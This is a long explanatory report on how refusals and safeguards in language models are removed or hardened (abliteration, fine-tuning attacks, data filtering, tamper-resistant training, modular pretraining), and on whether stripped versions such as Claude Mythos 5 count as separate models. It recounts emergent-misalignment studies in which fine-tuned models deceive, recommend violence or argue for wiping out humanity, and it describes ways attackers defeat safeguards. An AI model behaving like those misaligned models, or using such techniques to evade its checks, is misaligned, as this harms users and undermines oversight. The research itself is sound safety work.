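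FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the edit is a stopgap and that a military model needs its own post-training, without the examples that teach it to refuse soldiers' questions. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the measurements suggest that refusal can only partly be separated from ability in this model, and that removing the last refusals reduces ability the most.

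*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports losses in four models that reason in writing before they answer. After researchers erased the refusal direction, the models did worse on ten of the twelve evaluations, which included competition maths and graduate-level science. Scores typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms. But Lermen and colleagues saw no loss on a broad exam when they fine-tuned Llama 2, and Shi and colleagues detected none in GLM-5.3. The loss of capability evidently depends on the model, the method and the test, so a seller who says that an unrestricted variant is "just as capable" needs to specify the tasks.

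Abliteration can also change a model's judgment on tasks that involve no refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two models and their abliterated versions the same information about 60 Polish companies and asked whether each share price would rise or fall over the coming week. He repeated this for 18 weeks and collected 21,600 decisions. None of the models declined to answer, so the differences he found were side effects of the edit.

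The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points in Google's Gemma and 7 in Alibaba's Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when he asked them to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.11 in Qwen. None of the versions showed any skill at the task, so the abliterated Qwen was more confident without being more accurate, and therefore less well calibrated.

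This evidence covers one task in one language, and both altered models came from the same uploader, whose exact procedure is not public. The effects may not carry over to other tasks, such as medical advice. But an analyst who switched to the abliterated Qwen to avoid refusals would also have got more bullish and more confident advice, and a test of refusals would not have revealed this difference.

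### When a narrow change spreads

Researchers have found larger side effects when training models to behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

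Betley and colleagues found the effect in only 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The 6% figure is the better guide to how the model usually behaved, because they had picked the eight questions for their interesting results.

They also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training on code was not the cause. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself. However, Nadaf did not find this difference in the behaviour of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, where the versions trained on the course material gave misaligned answers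 slightly more often than those trained on the plain flawed code.

Later work has confirmed the effect in some models and not in others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun, while the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and each has more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models were less aligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

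Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the bad conduct usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced bad conduct, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of the skill. A developer can often prevent the bad conduct by testing the model during training and stopping before it appears.

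Domingues and colleagues ran a broader test in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad examples, including incorrect advice as well as insecure code. They measured eight kinds of misconduct, among them deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded test questions on the subject of the training. They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

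*Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)*

If a model deceived in half its answers before and three quarters afterwards, *Δ* is 0.5. Averaged over all the training sets and behaviours, *Δ* ranged from 0.001 in a Qwen model to 0.565 in a Mistral model. Nearly all the versions trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

The averages partly reflect a loss of ability and coherence. The Mistral model lost about 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect mistakes rather than worse conduct. All eight models became less coherent, one by 27 points. The Qwen model may have been nearly immune because of its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method altered only some of the components that the other models rely on. Each combination had only one training run. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with size,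 perhaps because they used more kinds of bad example and none of their models had more than 70 billion weights.

They found that, averaged over the 13 training sets, no model's refusal rate changed by more than about 6 percentage points, not even that of the Mistral model, whose conduct changed most. A model can therefore refuse about as often as before while its other behaviour gets considerably worse, so counting its refusals won't show whether its values have changed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that nearly all of a model's refusals can disappear while its knowledge stays the same.

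One explanation for why training on flawed code affects a model's views on humanity is that pretraining text contains many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes the model act more like the bad characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that such training strengthens internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

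Nadaf found a related structure in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any bad training. Blocking it during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the model that had not been fine-tuned produced them in up to 45.4% of cases. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

This explanation is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis because the fine-tuning may well have selected something pretraining had already supplied, although it selected a whole character rather than one habit. A developer who trains a model to hold a single new view could have the same problem if the model associates that view with a particular sort of person.

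Removing refusals does not necessarily have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less could produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. However, their experiments used insecure code and medical data, and did not include a model trained to answer legitimate military questions. Answering those questions might suggest a helpful officer, whereas writing insecure code suggests a careless or malicious programmer. Fafuła's results show that removing refusals can have side effects, but optimism about Polish shares is much less serious than sabotage.

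### Is a model without safety training "a fundamentally different system"?

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, made the strongest claim against the "setting" view during the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, published on 9 March, they argue that safety in models like Claude is "architectural". They write that developers build it in through training and that it shapes how the model reasons, so removing it produces "a fundamentally different system" whose behaviour is unpredictable when the stakes are high.

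They are right that trained refusals are part of the weights and that removing them can alter other behaviour. Fafuła tested this directly and reached a similar view, calling an abliterated model "a different decision-maker". But "architectural" is misleading, because in engineering a model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which stays the same when someone retrains the model or erases a direction from its weights.

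The word "fundamentally" is harder to defend when a model's refusals change. The largest Qwen model that Dombrowski and colleagues altered kept its knowledge and the quality of its ordinary answers, and EdgeRunner's model lost only 2% on military tasks when it began answering most of the soldiers' questions. The word fits better when removing nearly every refusal makes the model much less capable, or when retraining changes its conduct across many subjects, as in emergent misalignment.

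The claim that the effects are unpredictable is better supported. Nobody could have predicted that the same kind of edit would make Qwen more confident and Gemma slightly less so. Anyone who removes a model's refusals therefore needs to retest it on the work it will do, including work it never refused. Other fine-tuning also requires retesting, and that doesn't make every fine-tuned model a fundamentally different system.

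Lee and colleagues describe Claude Gov as a version of Anthropic's model, which is inconsistent with their own standard. If loosening the safety training always produced a fundamentally different system, Claude Gov would already have been a different system.

They also present their argument as a summary of Amodei's, but his point about unreliable models was different. It would be a reason to keep current models out of fully autonomous weapons even with all their safety training in place.

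## Can safety be built in so that it is expensive to remove?

Lee and colleagues were wrong to describe safety as "architectural" in today's models, but a developer could build a model that came closer to their description. Refusals are easy to remove because developers usually add them after the model has the relevant knowledge, but language models don't require that order.

Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, or confine it to a removable part of the model. They can also train a model to resist alteration, or to give wrong answers if someone removes its refusals. Researchers tested all of these methods in 2025 and 2026, mostly on small models. The results help show how much an unrestricted version would cost to make and who would face that cost, because a developer usually keeps data and earlier copies of the model that outsiders don't have.

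### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone build a weapon, and tested for this knowledge with questions on related but harmless science. Their simpler filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A more careful version passed the documents flagged by this list to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

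The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit-breaking in models with no other defence.

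This attack still cost little compared with the original training. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 at the rental price assumed above for Kimi K2.5. By the same rule of thumb, pretraining one of these models on its 550 billion tokens would cost about $32,000. So the filtered models withstood an attack costing about 1/450 as much as their pretraining, a much larger share than the 1/8,000 that removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals. The experiment doesn't show what an attacker could do with a hundred times that budget.

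By Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, filtering makes an altered model less dangerous by reducing its knowledge. If someone removes a filtered model's refusals, the model tries to answer but often can't.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, each written by an AI model from the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held against fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. *Deep Ignorance* also notes that someone who can find the right paper may gain little from the model anyway.

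They also suggest that a developer could connect a hosted model to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only. The restricted and unrestricted versions would then have the same weights, and the setting would be whether the model can access the database.

Filtering out whole documents can also remove useful text, since a harmless document may contain a few dangerous words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was only about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

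Restoring that model's medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring a model treated with a leading unlearning method, which tries to scramble knowledge after pretraining. As the models grew, however, relearning took less training as a share of pretraining. A very large filtered model might therefore need less training to restore, relative to its pretraining, than these small ones did.

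Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. After the same refusal training, the model trained without the filtered medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. A developer can therefore filter a subject from a model's training data and still train the model to refuse questions about it.

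Filtering training data suits restrictions on what a model knows, but the two bans in the Pentagon's contract restricted how the model could be used. A model that can search the phone records of foreign suspects can also search those of Americans. If Anthropic withheld enough documents to remove that ability, it would also make the model worse at intelligence work that the contract allows.

### Putting safety into pretraining

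Developers can also shape a model's behavior during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered unsafe web text, rewrote some of it as safer accounts, added examples of refusals, and tagged text as harmful or safe. They released a series of 1.7-billion-weight models, each trained with a different combination of these methods.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested which combinations survive the removal of refusals. The researchers suppressed a refusal direction in six models from the series and four widely used open-weight models, in each case while the model was running. They gave every model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the change.

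The model trained on filtered and rewritten text refused the most harmful requests before the edit but answered many of them afterward. Adding either tags or refusals to the training made this drop smaller. The model trained with all of these methods held up best, still refusing most harmful requests. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining the methods spreads the signs of danger across many internal features, so erasing one direction removes less. Among the four widely used models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 lost none.

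The Qwen3 result casts some doubt on the test, because *Fool's Gold* removed the refusals from a Qwen3 model of the same size, 14 billion weights. The results may differ because the two papers found the refusal direction in different ways. The usual method subtracts a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Agnihotri and colleagues first subtracted each set's own average from its activity, which removes exactly that difference, and then took the direction in which the remaining activity varied most. Their edit may have missed much of the refusal signal. A stronger edit, or fine-tuning, which they did not try, might defeat the combined recipe as well.

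### Training a model to resist alteration

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack on the model, measures how the altered model behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. The developer looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

*H(A(θ)) + λ · L(θ)*

Here *θ* is the weights the developer will release, and *A(θ)* is those weights after the simulated attack. *H* measures how harmful the attacked model is, *L* measures how badly the released model does its ordinary work, and *λ* sets how much the developer prioritizes that work. The main difficulty is that real attackers can use attacks the developer did not simulate.

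These methods have done much worse in independent tests than in the papers that introduced them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of papers on such defences, which often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues then altered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, using nine kinds of attack. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, as a determined attacker might, and counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general exam. They rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Every model's answers scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including those of five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened.

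The best-performing of the five used TAR, a well-known form of tamper-resistant training. It lowered the worst score modestly, from 0.88 to 0.76, but the hardened model got only about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hardening worked better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster failed against the full attack. The limited attacker is more like a customer who slips a few bad examples into a developer's fine-tuning service than someone who holds the weights.

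An attacker may not need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that many defences assume the attacker has to teach the model something harmful, although the model has often learned it during pretraining. Well-known attacks that only bring out existing knowledge raised success rates against the hardened models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Kuo and colleagues propose training models against abliteration too. According to *Fool's Gold*, variants of abliteration still got past this defence 49% to 68% of the time in Kuo and colleagues' own tests.

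### Making a stripped model unreliable

*Fool's Gold*, from Microsoft, instead assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. The developer simulates abliteration during training and teaches the model, in that altered state, to give fluent answers with a critical error, such as a wrong quantity or temperature. Other parts of the training largely preserve the unaltered model's refusals and ordinary answers.

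An experiment with a harmless marker phrase showed that training can make a behaviour appear almost only after abliteration. A Qwen3 model trained to produce the phrase under simulated abliteration used it in 0.55% of its answers before real abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. When the same model was trained to produce the phrase in the ordinary way, abliteration almost eliminated it.

The defence met its targets in seven of eight models. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of these models' answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail, as judged by another AI model. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. After further training that rewarded one abliterated model for complying, more than half of its answers were still flawed, because a false answer looks as compliant as a true one.

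An attacker can recover some of the correct details by asking the same question repeatedly. In a test on 24 requests per model, the researchers collected 64 answers to each request and kept the most common value for every critical detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8% of the requests with the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, and for 63% with a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion. The defence also doesn't help if an undefended copy of the model is public, since the attacker can remove the safeguards from that copy instead.

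This defence would make a model stripped of its refusals a worse product, and a test of refusals could not detect the difference. A laboratory that removed the refusals for legitimate work on protection against chemical weapons would get the same false answers as a terrorist. The developer would not have this problem, because it could go back to the version it had before adding the defence.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

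In ordinary training, each text can change almost any weight, so knowledge of a subject spreads across the model. Developers can instead control which weights a given text can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia.

Researchers reserved a small part of the network for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights, and the researchers switched those weights off when training the model on articles labelled as other subjects. Articles with uncertain labels could change any weight. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology and left most of its other knowledge in place.

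Restoring the model's normal knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for a model treated with an unlearning method. Strict data filtering matched the 92 million. Reserving part of the model for biology is less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is, because once that part has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from biology articles that the labels missed. The method required about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

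Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to the layers of a model. In the main experiment there were four, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each modified layer computes:

*h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in)*

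*E₁* is the core, which is always on, and *E₂* to *E₅* are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the operator has switched that module on and 0 if not. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run. Filtering would take five runs instead of one to make just five of these versions, one with no special subject and four with one each.

The switch can also be set partway between off and on. When the researchers gradually raised a module's *m* from 0 to 1, the ability returned to its normal level while general performance stayed the same. A companion post by Roland and colleagues describes modules that "can be switched on or off to control what the model knows".

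In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had much the same effect as never training the model on that module's subject. However, the test of whether an attacker could restore the knowledge used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not find out whether the separation survives post-training. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with useful knowledge for any method to separate.

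### Who would have to pay for the other version

The cost of converting a restricted model depends on where the restriction sits and on what the person converting it already has.

| How the restricted version differs | What its developer needs to make the other version | What an outsider with only the restricted weights needs |
|---|---|---|
| It learned to refuse in post-training | A small edit or brief fine-tuning | The same |
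| It never learned the material | Another pretraining run, or further training on the withheld text | The missing text, and probably more training than *Deep Ignorance* tried |
| It has tamper-resistant training | A copy from before the hardening | A well-chosen attack |
| It gives false answers once stripped | A copy from before the defence | Many repeated answers, or some way to check them |
| The developer has deleted a module | The copy that still has the module | The missing text and further training |

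A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart have different weights, and the unfiltered one can do things the filtered one can't, so it would be misleading to call them the same model with a setting changed. But the developer may be able to make both without repeating all of the pretraining. Roland and colleagues also trained a core model without the four special subjects, then taught it each one through a small set of added weights. This matched filtering on their tests and took about as much compute as a single run. Each subject had only about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion for the core, and they warn that such small sets of weights may not be able to hold a larger body of knowledge.

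If a model has a removable module, the word "setting" is almost literally correct for anyone who holds the complete model. It would not be correct for a customer who received the weights after the developer had deleted the module. The developer could therefore have one adjustable model, even though the versions with and without the module are two different models to the customer.

Developers are known to use one of these methods, filtering, in released models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes removing some harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data from the pretraining data of two open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports "considerable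 safety filtering" of pretraining data.

OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible and concluded that it still didn't reach the company's "High" risk level in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This result doesn't show how much the filtering contributed, because the model might have stayed below that level without it.

Anthropic has also experimented with filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about the same classes of weapon from models' training data. This cut the models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to the score from guessing, and preserved their useful abilities. ITPro reports that the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, a released model.

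Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it in a production training pipeline. Tamper-resistant training and deceptive answers also appear to have stayed in research so far.

Claude's values come from post-training, the stage of training that is cheapest to redo. Anthropic says it used "substantial post-training" to align Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, with the company's written values. Some of Claude's restrictions are outside the weights. Claude Fable 5, for example, has the same weights as Mythos 5, with added safeguards.

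## Do developers treat the two versions as one model or as two?

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one model but sells them under two names to different customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also offer less restricted versions of other models, some under separate names. When developers test a model for dangerous abilities, they often switch off its safeguards, then treat the result as evidence about the version the public uses.

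### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend or run important software, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 9 June Anthropic launched two successors. It described Fable 5 as a model of the same class that it had "made safe for general use", and put it on general sale. It described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" with safeguards lifted in some areas, and offered it only to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

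Fable's safeguards are classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also screen for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

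According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, businesses that connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a refusal, which is free if Fable has not yet produced any text. A company that switched from Mythos to Fable would therefore need to change its software to handle refusals, even though the underlying model is the same.

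Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, it said, Fable's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". If *c(x)* is the probability that the classifiers flag request *x*, the chance of getting answer *y* from Fable with fallback is roughly:

*F(y | x) = (1 − c(x)) · M(y | x) + c(x) · O(y | x)*

Here *M* and *O* are the chances of getting that answer from Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable behaves like Mythos on a request about a spreadsheet, where *c(x)* is close to 0. If the classifiers always catch a request, *c(x)* is 1 and the customer is using Opus.

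The 5% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular customer's experience. At launch, Anthropic had Fable hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biologist who bought it would have got Opus 4.8 for much of her work. When Anthropic tested Fable's hacking ability with the model set to block flagged requests rather than hand them over, Fable made no progress on the tasks. A company that tests networks by attacking them would quickly notice the difference from Mythos, though an accountant could use Fable for months without noticing any.

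Both versions cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. They also have the same input and output limits. Anthropic charged no premium for lifting the safeguards and controlled access by vetting customers instead. The equal price is consistent with the two being one model, since they should cost about the same to run. But this is weak evidence because companies often sell different products at the same price.

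The two names don't correspond neatly to two sets of safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised some biology researchers "Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed", keeping the cyber safeguards in place, but elsewhere in the announcement it listed the same arrangement as a form of Mythos 5. Anthropic later updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms and kept the name. It also temporarily suspended both versions under a government directive.

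### What tests of Mythos reveal about Fable

Before the launch, Anthropic ran an automated test of Mythos 5 for misaligned conduct, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. The rate was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic inferred that Fable's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's, "given that they are the same underlying model".

The inference is reasonable because a classifier can stop an answer from reaching the user but can't change how inclined the model is to deceive. The inference also has to hold for the requests that Fable hands over to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had about the same level of misaligned conduct, so the handover probably makes little difference here. It could make a large difference if Anthropic used a fallback model with more misaligned conduct.

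Tests of Mythos could not show how well Fable's classifiers worked, so Anthropic tested them on Fable. It offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing.

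Mythos 5 is unrestricted only in that it lacks some of Fable's classifiers. It has the same post-training as Fable, including whatever refusals and values that training produced. Comparing them therefore can't show whether a Claude model retrained to hold different values would still be the same model.

### The November versions

The same was true of version 5.2, which followed version 5.1. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model", and attributed the difference to Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Gangwar (2026) reported the same in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. Fable and Mythos both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. By then, organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos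 through two verification programmes.

Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, combines the two versions in a table of test results. The column headed "Fable 5.2" contains Mythos 5.2's scores, labeled as such, for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test. Mythos scored 89.6% on the cybersecurity test that involves rediscovering known software flaws. A security firm that bought Fable 5.2 because of that score should not expect the same performance, since Anthropic warns on the same page that the safeguards block or limit Fable's work in this area.

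The table gives scores for both versions on only one test, a scientific research test on which Fable 5.2 got 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 got 75.3%. A gap that small could come from an occasional fallback or from chance.

Unlike Fable, Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the same name when Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for security teams that pass the company's checks. In the table, its cybersecurity scores carry only the note "without safeguards". If loosening a model's safeguards made it a different model, Opus 5.5 would need a second name as much as Fable does.

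Google also keeps the same name for both versions. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### Versions with different training

Claude Gov differs from the commercial Claude in both training and safeguards, so Anthropic has a stronger reason to treat it as a separate model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Claude Gov as "dedicated models for national security users". The court also said that the CDC, the US public health agency, encountered refusals because it used the commercial model instead of a "specially tailored" one.

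Anthropic had given the same explanation during its negotiations with the Department of War. An email in the court record, apparently from Anthropic, describes the problem at the CDC, "which was using our commercial model", as almost resolved. Anthropic was treating the two as different models, and the difference mattered in practice to the customer.

The court's explanation implies that a tailored model would have answered the CDC's prompts. That is plausible, but the CDC might have needed a version tailored to its own work. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov as refusing less when handling classified information, and a public health agency is more likely to run into refusals when it asks about diseases. The CDC also may not have had to change models. The court wrote that Anthropic worked to "enable use of the model", which suggests that the agency kept the commercial version with some restrictions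 adjusted.

In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government, so access is no longer limited to soldiers and intelligence officers.

OpenAI sells separately named models for cybersecurity. It released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth such model that year, on 5 November 2026 and at first offered it to only a few approved customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) calls it an Astra model, a name taken from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Shao reports that OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at security work and to refuse less often when a task could help either an attacker or a defender. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says the August version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, offers "high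 compliance" for authorised research into software flaws.

The extra training does more than remove refusals. GPT-6 Cyber does better than GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, according to OpenAI, and researchers used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set for a task, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. GPT-6 Cyber has different weights, behaviour and customers from GPT-6 Astra, so it is a different model, though the two are closely related.

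| Less restricted version | How it differs from the standard version | Does it have its own name? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.2 | Fewer classifiers | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 for verified users | Adjusted safeguards | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon for vetted defenders | No cyber guardrails | No |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Further training in skills, refusals and staying within a task's limits | Yes |
| Claude Gov | Different training, fewer real-time safeguards and a looser usage policy | Yes |

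In these cases, every version with different training has its own name, but so do some versions that differ only in their safeguards. A separate name is therefore poor evidence that two versions have different weights.

GPT-6 Astra also has something close to a literal setting for refusals. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports training the model to have an adjustable "refusal boundary", the line between requests it answers and requests it declines. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, it moves this boundary so that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to train a second model to answer a question for one customer and refuse it for another. OpenAI describes using the setting only to make the model more cautious than usual.

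### Testing with the safeguards off

A model's refusal in a safety test doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Developers want to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed, because attackers may find a jailbreak or steal the weights.

Developers have two main ways to test how dangerous a released model could be and what safeguards it needs. They can turn off the classifiers and test the same weights, or they can test a helpful-only model, a version they have trained to comply without refusing. Customers don't normally get helpful-only models.

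OpenAI's risk ratings depend on this approach. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things, according to an OpenAI post on preparing for such models. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Because both conditions concern what the model can do, adding a classifier would not lower the rating, though it might make the model safe enough to release.

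On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of this kind in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
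|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, but warned that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on.

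These two statements are compatible, because the rating is about the model's ability and the warning is about what a member of the public can get it to do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test with its safeguards off, which is a good reason to think the public version could not have broken into this network either, since safeguards only take options away. But GPT-6.2 Astra's success does not show that a customer could do the same, because that also depends on how well the safeguards work.

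How well the results apply to the public version also depends on which safeguards the testers disabled. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers only to "cyber safeguards". If these were classifiers, AISI could have tested the same weights that the public uses. But OpenAI counts the model's own trained refusals among its safeguards, and disabling those would normally require different weights. GPT-6.2 Astra's weights may have differed slightly in any case, because AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November.

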